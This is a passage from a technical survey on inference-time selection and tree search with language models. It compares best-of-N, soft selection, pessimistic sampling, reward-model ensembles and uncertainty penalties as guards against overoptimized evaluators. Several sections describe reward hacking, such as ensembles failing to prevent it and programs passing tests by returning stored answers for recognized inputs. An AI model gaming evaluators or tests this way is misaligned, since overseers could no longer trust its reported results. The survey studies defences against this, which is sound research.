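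Long, unstructured reasoning is also hard to divide into steps that an evaluator can score. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) notes this difficulty for its own step-by-step search, but reports that the search, using older 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, substantially outperformed GPT-OSS-120B on its commonsense task.

Training has partly moved away from step scores as well. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded correct final answers and proper formatting. It used no process reward model, partly because a model can learn to write steps that only look correct. Wei and colleagues describe systems that still use Monte Carlo tree search to find good solutions, then train the language model on them. If an exact check filters those solutions, a misleading evaluator wastes computation and leaves gaps in the data,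 but it can't cause a wrong answer to be accepted.

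## Pessimism tested on the choice among complete answers

Choosing among complete answers avoids the problems of scoring partial ones. It is also easier to study, because researchers can generate thousands of answers to each question once, then test many selection rules on the same pool.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that the true quality of the answer best-of-N chooses first improves and then drops as N grows. To measure quality cheaply, they treated one "gold" reward model as the truth and trained others on its preferences. Khalaf and colleagues later used the same design. In more recent experiments, researchers check the answers to mathematics problems directly. The same pattern often appears, but in tests by Huang and colleagues, accuracy with some evaluators kept rising with N.

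### Softened selection

The simplest safeguard is to sometimes pick an answer other than the highest-scoring one. Soft best-of-N draws N answers and picks one at random, with each answer's probability proportional to e^(s × score). At s = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as s grows the rule approaches best-of-N.

Suppose a language model writes ten solutions to the divisor problem. One scores 0.9, three score 0.7 and six score 0.5. With s = 10, the top solution is chosen 66% of the time, each of the next three 9%, and each of the rest about 1%.

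Khalaf and colleagues worked out when to stop raising s. As s rises, the expected true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true value among the answers the rule favours at that s. While this covariance is positive, higher scores go with better answers, and the best s is where it reaches zero. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this point from a sample of answers with known true values. If higher scores go with worse answers from the start, the best choice is s = 0, which returns a random answer.

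One test used 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt. True value was defined to match the score except among the top-scoring few percent, where it fell as the score rose. When the mismatch affected the top 5%, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-N once N reached about 50. With trained reward models, tuned soft selection reached the peak without declining afterward.

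So soft selection mainly protects against an N that is too large. A developer with true values for calibration could use them to choose N directly, and would then generate fewer answers. Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing the number of answers from a Poisson distribution, which leaves only one setting to tune. When scores are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence of this method is within 0.007 nats of the minimum possible for the same average score.

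#### A test on robot control

Vanshaj Khattar and colleagues (2026) tried soft selection on a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The model proposed 75 short movements at a time, and a physics simulator predicted and scored the result of each. The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator, so this wasn't a test of a learned evaluator. Each cell shows the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task safely, then the share with a safety violation.

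| Error in the simulator | Best-of-75 | Soft selection | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% | 16 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% | 8 |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% | 2 |

Without selection, the figures were 43.8% and 10.3%. Each percentage comes from 600 episodes, so a difference of four points could partly be chance. No single value of s was best throughout. Best-of-75 with an error-free simulator completed only 49.8% of tasks safely, less than soft selection did with two of the faulty simulators. Either this result was partly chance, or the score was a poor basis for selection even without simulator errors, because it covered only the next five control steps.

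Khattar and colleagues also tested a rule that first discards every movement the simulator predicts to be unsafe. With noisy object positions, this rule still chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. The simulator had rated all of these movements safe, so no filter based on its predictions could have caught them. A safeguard therefore has to limit how much a high score can help any answer, or use some other sign that the score is unreliable.

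### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues take the first approach. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, needs a language model to sample from, a reward model, a number of samples N and a constant β that sets the degree of caution. It works as follows:

1. Generate N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff at which the average of max(0, score − cutoff) over all N answers equals β.
3. Give each answer above the cutoff the weight (score − cutoff)/β, and every other answer zero.
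4. Go through the answers, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the weight that the highest possible score would get. Return the first one accepted.

The last step is rejection sampling, which turns draws from one distribution into draws from another, using each answer's density ratio as its weight. The resulting distribution maximizes the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the language model.

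For the ten solutions above, β = 0.1 gives a cutoff of 0.5. The top solution has a weight of 4, so the method selects it 40% of the time. The next three each have a weight of 2 and are selected 20% of the time, and the rest are never selected. If scores can go up to 1, the highest possible weight is 5, so the method accepts the top solution with 80% probability and each of the next three with 40% probability. With β = 0.02, the cutoff rises to 0.7 and the method always selects the top solution, as best-of-N does.

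Now suppose that 1 solution in 100 is worthless but has the maximum score of 1, and that the other proportions stay about the same. At β = 0.1, the method returns a worthless solution about 5% of the time, no matter how many solutions it draws. Best-of-N would almost certainly return one at N = 1,000.

#### What the guarantee covers

Let ε² be the evaluator's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary answers, and let C be the average density ratio of whatever policy we compare the method with. C is low when coverage is good. Up to a constant factor, the loss relative to that policy is at most

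ε√C + βC + ε²/β

As the density-ratio bound showed, every method has some problem on which its loss is at least of the order of the first term. The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. At β = ε/√C all three terms are equal, so the method matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant.

Best-of-N doesn't match it in general. Even with the best N, its worst-case loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3), so reducing the evaluator's error by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the loss by a factor of about 100 instead of 1,000. Best-of-N does match it if the comparison policy's largest density ratio is also low.

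The bound can still be loose. With scores from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 and C = 25, each term is 0.5, and their sum exceeds the full range of scores.

Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic", but they prove only that, for a fixed β, the bound holds for every sufficiently large N. They note that quality may still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, though it won't fall below that level. The guaranteed level can be lower than the quality of a random answer. On the four plans compared earlier, a chi-squared penalty did worse than imitation at every strength.

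#### Results and price

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers per question and compared their method with best-of-N at N = 8,192. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer from Mistral 7B, for the smallest evaluator (OASST) and the largest (ARMO-RM).

| Questions | OASST, pessimism | OASST, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
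| GSM8K | +4.2 | −12.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |
| MMLU mathematics and chemistry | +1.3 | −1.7 | +24.6 | +22.2 |
| MATH | +10.3 | −20.1 | +91.4 | +102.1 |

InferenceTimePessimism had a higher average than best-of-N in 28 of the 44 combinations of language model, evaluator and question set, a lower average in 15, and the same average in one. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. Pessimism never did worse with OASST, but it did worse in 7 of 11 cases with ARMO-RM. It therefore prevents large losses when the evaluator is poor, but gives up some gains when the evaluator is good.

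The comparison is biased towards pessimism, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each case but kept N fixed. They found that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well as the pessimistic method. They suspect this is because each answer in these tests is either right or wrong, which makes the largest and average density ratios of the ideal policy equal. Grading whole proofs might show a larger difference between the methods.

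The method adds modest computation, needing roughly 1/β samples when scores run from 0 to 1. Rejection sampling for a KL penalty can need about e^(1/β) samples, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Tuning β is harder, since its ideal value depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

### Reward-model ensembles

The other approach is to look for signs that a particular score is unreliable, such as disagreement among several evaluators. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size.

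On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run as the one choosing also overrated its choices, and this problem persisted in larger models.

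Scores from different reward models may not be directly comparable, because the models usually learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to all of one model's scores for a prompt wouldn't affect its training loss, but it would stop that model from ever giving the lowest score in the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented such shifts by adding a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

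The experiments combined the scores of an ensemble's members using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The minimum is the most pessimistic of these, and it generally did worse than the others. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs beat ensembles whose members shared one, and both beat single models.

None of the ensembles eliminated reward hacking, because all their members shared some errors. Optimizing for factual accuracy produced summaries that were too short, while optimizing for summary quality made them too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. The earlier work that reported more success with ensembles used labels generated by another reward model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences.

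The most effective ensemble also takes the most compute, because it needs several pretraining runs and several scores for every answer. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, such as one shared network with several output layers, small sets of added weights for each member, or a single model made by averaging the weights of several. But as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, the work on added weights and weight averaging that followed their own used only models with the same pretraining, so it gave up the diversity that helped most.

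### Caution

An evaluator may also be unreliable on answers that look unfamiliar to it. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Zhuohao Yu, Zhiwei Steven Wu and Adam Block measure unfamiliarity with a second network, called the predictor. It learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activations at its tenth layer, using answers that the language model wrote to ordinary training questions. No one has to label these answers as right or wrong. The predictor should do well on typical answers and badly on strange ones, so its error serves as the width:

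cautious score = reward − λ × prediction error

The name reverses "curiosity", a method that rewards an agent for reaching states where its predictions fail.

The researchers trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K questions, then tested it on three question sets with Llama-3.2-3B as the language model and OASST as the evaluator. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

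| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K the penalty almost eliminated the decline and raised the peak by 3.3 points. The higher peak is a stronger result than those of soft selection and InferenceTimePessimism, which have mostly matched a well-tuned best-of-N.

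#### What the penalty detects

On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, ignoring the reward model worked best, and adding its score to the penalty halved the accuracy at N = 512. A lower confidence bound assumes that the score is a useful estimate with some error. Here the highest scores went to wrong answers, so no width of the bound could make the score worth including.

The penalty's success there is surprising, since the predictor had learned only from answers to school mathematics problems. Formatting may explain much of it. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final answer after a special marker, and in the researchers' own examples the preferred answers have this marker and the penalized ones don't. The researchers also note that the penalty alone helps on easy problems by filtering out badly formatted answers. Many BigBench-Hard questions are multiple choice or yes-or-no, so even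 guessing should score far above 1.7%. So many of the answers that the reward model chose may have lacked a final answer that the grader could read.

The penalty may still detect real errors, since some of the badly formatted examples were also wrong. Grading every answer for correctness regardless of format would show how much of the gain remains.

#### Price and theory

Caution takes about as much extra computation per answer as scoring does, and the extra passes can run in parallel. Training used at most 5,000 examples. In the experiments, λ sets the weight on the penalty, from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone). In a separate GSM8K test, accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5% at λ = 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. The best value on the other two question sets was apparently closer to 1, so choosing λ well requires some labelled answers from the new task.

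The predictor also has to reproduce the activations well, but not too well. A more elaborate version had about half the error, but accuracy at N = 512 was about 80% instead of 82%, apparently because it could also reproduce the activations for unfamiliar answers. The target matters too, since accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9% when the predictor had to match a random network instead of the reward model.

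Yu, Wu and Block proved that pessimism beats best-of-N in a simplified model where answers are points in space. The reward model is exactly right along a few familiar directions and wrong along the others. True value depends only on the familiar directions, so an unfamiliar feature can never make an answer better. The proof therefore leaves out pessimism's main drawback, which is that it can reject good answers merely because they look unfamiliar.

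### The dispute over conservatism

Yu, Wu and Block call InferenceTimePessimism, which Block co-invented, "overly conservative in practice". They argue that a limit on the whole distribution penalizes all unusual answers alike, whether or not the evaluator is likely to be wrong about them. The formula supports part of this argument, since any two answers with the same score get the same density ratio. Caution can treat two such answers differently. In the researchers' comparison on GSM8K, it resisted the decline better than chi-squared limits, soft selection and Poisson sampling.

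But caution detects unfamiliarity rather than error, so it can miss an overrated answer that looks ordinary. A density-ratio limit still restricts how often such an answer is chosen. These experiments also measure average accuracy, which counts every wrong answer equally, so they don't capture the benefit of a limit designed to prevent rare, severe errors.

Hsu, Lei and Chen argue in *Best-of-Tails* (2026) that the right amount of caution depends on the prompt. They scale scores from 0 to 1 and estimate how common near-perfect scores are. In their model, the chance of a score within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). At κ = 2, 10% of answers score above 0.99, while at κ = 0.5 only 1 in 10,000 does. When high scores are common, they recommend weights that rise linearly with the score, as in InferenceTimePessimism. When high scores are rare, they recommend the exponential weights of soft best-of-N,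 which are better at picking out the few best answers.

The adaptive method estimates κ from the top √N scores and moves between the two kinds of weight. In tests with N up to 1,024, true value eventually declined under best-of-N and soft best-of-N, and levelled off early under InferenceTimePessimism. The adaptive method reached a higher true value than InferenceTimePessimism without declining. But it adds settings that need validation, and its estimate of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

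The theory behind the rule is less convincing than the results. It compares upper bounds on the loss, but a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. κ describes the scores, not their errors, so if the rare high scorers on some prompt are all wrong, a low κ still leads the system to trust them.

The evidence that InferenceTimePessimism levels off too soon also has a problem. The formula that Hsu and colleagues give for it leaves out the cutoff, so each answer's weight is proportional to its score. On the ten solutions above, that formula would choose the top one only 15% of the time, whatever the penalty's strength. With the cutoff, the method chooses it 40% of the time at β = 0.1 and every time at β = 0.02. If the experiments used the formula as written, they tested a much more conservative rule than the one Huang and colleagues proposed.

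## What carries over to tree search, and what it costs

Unlike a choice among complete answers, a tree search gathers more evidence about each branch as it runs. This removes some of the uncertainty, but the rest remains however long the search continues.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a search on the divisor problem has visited the line "add one to each exponent" twice, and both continuations scored badly. Two scores are weak evidence about a branch with many continuations, but more visits will soon reduce the sampling error. If the evaluator scores every short solution too low, however, the hundredth continuation will have the same error as the first, and more visits will make the average more precise without bringing it closer to the true value.

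Optimism suits the uncertainty that exploring can remove, and pessimism suits evaluator error when the system commits to an answer. A single formula can include both:

average score + c√(2 ln P / n) − βσ

The middle term is an exploration bonus for a branch with n visits whose parent has P visits. The last term subtracts βσ, where β is a constant and σ is the estimated size of the evaluator's error on that branch.

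Take c = 0.2, β = 1 and P = 100. Branch A averages 0.70 after 4 visits, with σ = 0.30, and branch B averages 0.60 after 96 visits, with σ = 0.05. The formula gives 0.70 for A and 0.61 for B, so the search visits A next. When the time comes to commit, the system should drop the bonus, which leaves 0.40 for A and 0.55 for B. Unless the extra visits have changed those figures, it explores A and then chooses B. (B* makes a similar distinction by keeping an upper and a lower bound for each option.)

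Search can remove evaluator error when its branches end in results that don't depend on the evaluator. In chess, the rules determine who has won a finished game, so a deep enough search replaces the evaluator's estimates with actual results. For an essay or an unchecked solution, the evaluator also scores the finished work, and that score can still be wrong.

### Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search

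Outside language, researchers have already combined optimistic exploration with pessimistic values. Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train an ensemble of world-models on recorded data and run a tree search inside them. The search works as follows:

1. Give each model in the ensemble a probability. The probabilities start equal, and Bayes' rule updates them on the recorded steps that led to the current state.
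2. From each node, follow the action with the highest average return plus exploration bonus. Robot actions are continuous, so the search can't try them all. It adds a new action only as visits accumulate, for example about 10 actions after 100 visits.
3. Draw the reward and next state from the models, weighted by their probabilities, then update those probabilities again.
4. Subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is λ times the standard deviation, across the ensemble, of the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
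5. Pass the penalized return back up the path and update the averages.

The penalty measures disagreement about value, so an action is not penalized when the models predict different but equally good next states. The updated probabilities let the search rely on whichever models have predicted the current path best, but Chen and colleagues note that every model may be wrong in some regions. The penalty is meant for those regions, although it misses any error that all the models share.

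The search runs only during training. A policy network learns from the paths it produces, and the finished robot controller uses the network alone.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues proved that, after E simulations, the search's estimate of the starting state's value differs from the best achievable value in the penalized model by at most

C/Eᵃ + γᵈε

with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast as E grows. Here C and a are positive constants, γ is the discount factor, d is the maximum search depth, and ε is the largest error of the value function that scores the ends of the paths. The proof assumes that the policy proposing new actions has some chance of proposing a nearly optimal one.

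More simulations therefore bring the search closer to the pessimistic model's value, not the true one. The search can converge on an overrated plan if λ is too small, or an overly cautious one if λ is too large. More simulations also don't reduce the term γᵈε, which is still 90% of ε when γ = 0.99 and the depth is 10.

The convergence can also be slow. In the proof, the exponent a shrinks with every level of the tree. Even at depth two, it is at most about 0.105, so halving the first term of the bound takes at least 700 times as many simulations. Real searches may converge much faster than the bound implies.

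#### What the experiments found

On 12 walking and running datasets from D4RL, the method averaged 80.3, compared with 76.5 for the next best method in the study. Chen and colleagues then rebuilt it on an older codebase, with that codebase's penalty, to separate the effects of its parts. The table shows average scores.

| Version | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No tree search | 71.1 | 55.4 |
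| Tree search | 74.5 | 60.6 |
| Tree search, with a policy trained to imitate its choices | 74.6 | 68.0 |

In the first two rows, the penalty adds about 14 to 16 points, while tree search adds 3 to 5. On average, search helped slightly more without the penalty than with it, even though search has more opportunity to exploit the models' errors when there is no penalty. These results come from only three training runs per dataset.

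The penalty raised the score of the main search method on 8 of the 12 datasets. Removing the penalty cut the score from 76.2 to 26.6 on a half-expert dataset for the running cheetah, but raised it from 96.7 to 104.4 on a medium-quality hopping dataset.

These results don't show that every good method needs a penalty. NEUBAY, which uses none, did about as well on similar tasks in Ni and colleagues' study. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, since Chen and colleagues list MOPO at 36.7 and Ni and colleagues list it at 70.3.

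Chen and colleagues also tested control of a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion. Over three target-following tasks, the average return was −20.6 with search and −28.0 without it, where zero is perfect. Conservative Q-learning scored −60.5. A learned simulator stood in for the real machine, so the results show how well the method handles one model's errors relative to another model.

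A shallower search is another possible safeguard. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, argue that errors accumulate as a search moves further from the recorded data. Their method looks one step ahead and trains the policy to stay close to good recorded actions. On Atari video games it scored 194%, where 100% is roughly human level, compared with 151% for MuZero Unplugged, which runs a full tree search in a learned model. The two methods also use the data differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the shallow search contributed.

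### Passing uncertainty up the tree

Chen and colleagues subtract the penalty from each reward before averaging. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, by Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), keeps value and uncertainty separate, so the search can use the uncertainty in either direction. Each new node gets an estimated value and an estimated error variance. If the errors at different steps are independent, the variance of a path's return follows the rule

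variance here = variance of the reward + γ² × variance from the next node onwards

The method then averages the standard deviations of all the paths through each branch. Every path uses the same learned models, so it wouldn't be safe to assume that their errors cancel. The method therefore doesn't reduce a branch's uncertainty merely because the search has visited it more often.

The search ranks actions by the sum of average return, β times this uncertainty, and the usual exploration bonus. A positive β directs an agent towards parts of the environment it hasn't learned about. Oren and colleagues propose a negative β for learning from fixed data, which would give the formula with σ above.

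Their main experiments test only positive values, so they don't test pessimism. In one, an agent wrote programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and was rewarded only when a program passed a set of tests. With the uncertainty bonus, it found a correct program for the harder of two tasks after far fewer attempts than the standard search. This supports optimism when an agent can run each program and learn from the result.

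### Falling back on the trusted policy

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, takes a different approach to uncertain actions. It neither lowers their scores nor forbids them, but keeps their probabilities exactly as they were under the baseline, the policy that produced the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced the rule, which works like this with a threshold of 50 trials:

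| Action | Baseline probability | Trials | Estimated value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.60 | 600 | 5 | 0 |
| Better | 0.39 | 390 | 7 | 0.99 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 10 | 20 | 0.01 |

The rare action's estimate of 20 has no effect. SPIBB leaves the action's probability at 0.01 and assigns the remaining probability to the best of the well-tested actions. The rare action's density ratio in this state is therefore 1, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer could raise it to 10. The rare action can still become more common overall if the new policy visits this state more often.

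The guarantee is that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most a margin ζ. It takes a lot of data. *More for Less* (2023) gives the number of trials needed for each action that the policy may change as

32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2SA × 2ˢ/δ)

where V is the largest possible value, S the number of states (also the exponent written here as s), A the number of actions and δ the allowed chance of failure. With 10 states, 4 actions, V = 1, γ = 0.9, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 4.6 million trials. The estimated improvement over the baseline can offset part of the margin. In practice, users treat the threshold as a setting to tune, so a working system may have much weaker protection than the theorem describes.

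The original SPIBB algorithm computes a policy for every state, which is impractical in large problems. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) introduces MCTS-SPIBB, which plans only for the states it visits. They proved that its policy converges to SPIBB's as the number of simulations grows. As with Chen and colleagues' method, more search leads towards the safeguarded policy rather than gradually overriding the safeguard.

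Applying this to a reasoning tree is difficult because almost every partial solution is new. Every count would be zero, so the rule would copy the language model at every step and the search would have no effect. A useful version would have to count similar partial solutions together, and the guarantee would then depend on how well it measured similarity.

### Uncertainty in language-model trees

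Few studies seem to have directly tested lower confidence bounds in tree search with language models. The closest published methods estimate the evaluator's uncertainty but use it to explore, randomize or rescore.

Uncertainty-aware value models output a distribution of values instead of a single number, with a wider spread for partial solutions unlike those in the training data. The search draws one value from each candidate's distribution and keeps the candidates with the highest draws. On GSM8K, this raised the share of problems solved by at least one of 16 samples from 85.8% to 90.5%, about the same as repeated sampling.

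Random draws can favor an uncertain candidate that a lower bound would rank below its rival. Suppose one candidate has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.02, while another has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20. If the distributions are normal, the uncertain candidate gets the higher draw about 31% of the time, but a lower bound would always rank it second. Part of the gain on GSM8K may therefore come from greater variety among the surviving paths. In earlier tests, random pruning had kept more valid paths than strict ranking.

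#### Scoring uncertain steps again

Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, describe a case where a lower bound would have worked. A process reward model gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct step. The researchers scored each step repeatedly with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and measured how much the scores varied. The variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the wrong step's score to 0.67 and the correct step's to 0.73, so the correct step would rank higher.

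Their method, however, finds uncertain steps that might compete with the best reliable one, scores those steps more times, and then gives more continuations to steps with higher average scores. It doesn't subtract anything from the scores. In their tests on competition mathematics, it beat best-of-N, beam search and three other search methods using the same amount of compute, with between 4 and 256 candidate paths.

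Song and colleagues also give a proof that taking uncertainty into account helps. They assume that at each of T steps, the search has a fixed chance of meeting an unfamiliar candidate that confuses the evaluator. An ordinary search then loses accuracy in proportion to T. For a search that accounts for uncertainty, their bound on the loss grows only about as fast as √(T ln T), provided the number of scoring passes grows in proportion to the step number.

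The proof assumes that the average of many scores equals the true value, so repeated scoring can remove all the error. But dropout can only average out variation within one trained network. If the network consistently overrates confident mistakes, averaging a thousand passes makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove that bias. In the theorem, the optimistic bonus is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it doesn't change which one the search picks, and the improvement in the bound comes entirely from averaging.

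#### A negative result

A separate method, also called Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search, trains a second model to predict when the step scores are unreliable. The search then generates more continuations where predicted unreliability is high. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* reports that the uncertainty model did well on held-out data similar to its training data but failed to improve the search. The method only matched beam search with instruction-tuned language models, and with reasoning models it did worse as the computing budget grew.

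The paper suggests that search leads to unfamiliar partial solutions on which both models are unreliable. This is the problem of the estimated width again, made harder because the uncertainty model looked accurate before the search began and then failed on cases that the search itself produced.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Song and colleagues used instruction-tuned models and measured variation in the evaluator's own scores instead of training a separate predictor. The failure on reasoning models matters more for current systems, but neither study tests a search that subtracts the uncertainty from the score.

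### Obstacles to pessimism in reasoning trees

#### Penalties that grow with length

Many of the offline methods subtract a penalty at every step. This is reasonable for a walking robot, which also receives a reward at every step, but a mathematics solution is rewarded only once, at the end. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, a 20-step solution loses 1.0, the full value of a correct answer, while a 4-step solution loses 0.2. The search would then rank a 4-step guess with a 30% chance of being right, which scores 0.1, above a 20-step solution that is certain to be right, which scores 0.

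The right total depends on how the errors are related. If the 0.05 is a standard deviation and the errors are independent, their variances add, and the total is 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22. If every step has the same error, the total is 0.05 × 20, or 1.0. Oren and colleagues give the rule for independent errors and recommend adding standard deviations when independence is doubtful, which restores the full penalty on long solutions.

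Averaging the penalties removes the bias against length, but it can hide a serious mistake. If one step in a 20-step solution has a penalty of 0.8 and the rest have none, the average is 0.04. Taking the largest penalty on the path would catch that step, though long solutions have more chances to contain a large one. A value function that scores the partial solution as a whole avoids adding up step estimates and needs only one width, for the current node. That width still has to be valid for unfamiliar solutions.

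#### Pruning as an early commitment

Beam search drops paths permanently, so a pessimistic score can eliminate an unusual step that is correct. Suppose a familiar step scores 0.55 ± 0.05 and an unusual one scores 0.70 ± 0.25. Their lower bounds are 0.50 and 0.45, so a beam with room for one path keeps the familiar step, even though the unusual one could be worth as much as 0.95.

The effect compounds over a long solution. If pessimism lowers the chance of keeping a valid path from 99% to 97% at each of 20 steps, the chance of still having a valid path at the end falls from 82% to 54%.

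A safer rule drops a path only when its upper bound is below another path's lower bound. In the example, it would keep both steps. But with wide intervals it would drop almost nothing, and four continuations at each of eight steps make 65,536 paths. A practical search therefore has to drop some paths without proof that they are worse. It can reduce the risk of dropping good ones by reserving a few places for uncertain paths and using pessimistic scores only to choose among finished solutions.

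#### Limits on the whole path

As with quantilizers, density ratios multiply from step to step. If a search picks the best of four continuations at each step, a total limit of about 1,000 allows only five such steps. The language model would have to write the rest of the solution without selection.

Applying a limit after the search doesn't solve the problem. If tree search has made a flawed solution 1,000 times as likely as it was under the language model, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses among the search's results can make it a further ten times as likely. The quantilizer's reference distribution is now the search's output, which nobody had a reason to trust.

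### When exact checks restore the classical case

An exact check on finished answers makes optimism much safer. If an overrated path leads to a wrong answer, the check rejects it and the search tries something else, so the mistake only wastes time. Wei and colleagues describe a persistent gap between the results of learned step scorers and those of perfect verifiers.

The check doesn't restore A*'s guarantee of finding the best path, because a language-model search may never generate the right step, or may discard it. If the check is exact, the search won't return a wrong answer, though it may fail to find one at all.

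#### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to the classical case. It tests every inference against fixed rules, so, apart from bugs in the checker, repeated attempts don't make a false proof more likely to pass. Many systems also check each step during the search and remove invalid ones from the tree. A learned evaluator still has to estimate which valid steps will lead to a complete proof, but its errors affect only whether the search finds a proof and how quickly.

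The check shows only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If that statement omits a condition or describes an easier problem, the search may return a valid proof of the wrong claim. Someone therefore has to compare the statement with the original problem, but only once, not for every candidate proof.

#### Software tests

Tests are exact about the inputs they cover and say much less about the rest. Suppose a wrong program has a 50% chance of passing each of ten independent tests. About 1 wrong program in 1,024 then passes all ten. The limit on resampling from Iyengar's formula depends on how often the language model writes a correct program:

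| Share of programs that are correct | Share of passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The same tests are almost exact on an easy problem and nearly worthless on a very hard one, and people most want to search longer on hard problems. Ten more independent tests would raise the middle figure to 99.9%, but real tests often miss the same errors, so an incorrect program that passes ten may be likely to pass the next ten too.

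A program can also pass by recognizing the test inputs and returning stored answers. Adding visible tests doesn't prevent this, since the program can store more answers. Developers can keep some tests hidden and run them only on the final choice. If the search uses those results to keep trying until a program passes, the hidden tests become part of what it optimizes and no longer provide an independent check.

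### What the safeguards cost

#### Computation

Song and colleagues measured 571 milliseconds to generate one reasoning step and 32 milliseconds to score it once with dropout. Accuracy stopped improving noticeably after about seven initial scoring passes. Seven passes take 192 milliseconds longer than one, so the extra scoring for three steps takes about as long as generating a fourth. A search with a fixed budget therefore has to consider fewer candidates. Wei and colleagues name computation and the quality of the scores as the two main bottlenecks in tree search, and repeated scoring uses more computation to improve the scores.

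Tree search can make training much slower. Chen and colleagues' method took an average of 41 hours per dataset, compared with 4 hours for the version without tree search. In their controlled comparison, tree search raised the average score by 3.4 points. The trained policy ran without search, so using it didn't take this extra time.

#### Plateaus

With a fixed limit, extra search eventually stops improving the answers, as happened with InferenceTimePessimism. This happens even when the evaluator is perfect. If true values follow a standard normal distribution, a 0.1-quantilizer averages 1.75 however many answers it draws. Best-of-N with the same perfect evaluator passes that average at about 15 answers, reaches 2.51 at 100 and keeps rising. Lowering q to 0.001 raises the quantilizer's average to 3.37, but also multiplies the upper bound on the probability of hidden harms by 100.

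A pessimistic search prefers well-measured options and gains nothing from a better but unfamiliar one until the uncertainty about it shrinks. Extra visits to the tree can't reduce the evaluator's error, so designers have to collect more data or improve the evaluator.

#### Rare answers

A cap of 1/q on the density ratio means that selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most 1/q, which is log₂(1/q) doublings, or bits. The table applies this limit to a correct solution that the language model would write once in a million attempts.

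| Cap on the density ratio | Bits of selection | Highest chance of returning the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1 |

The cap restricts brilliant and disastrous solutions equally if they are equally rare. Over a 20-step solution, 10 bits is half a bit per step, enough to discard only the worst 29% of options at each step. A better language model can ease this restriction by making good solutions more common, so that they need less selection.

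With an exact check, the cap isn't needed to keep out wrong answers. A system could keep sampling until it found a solution that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on each attempt, and it would have an even chance of finding it within about 693,000 attempts.
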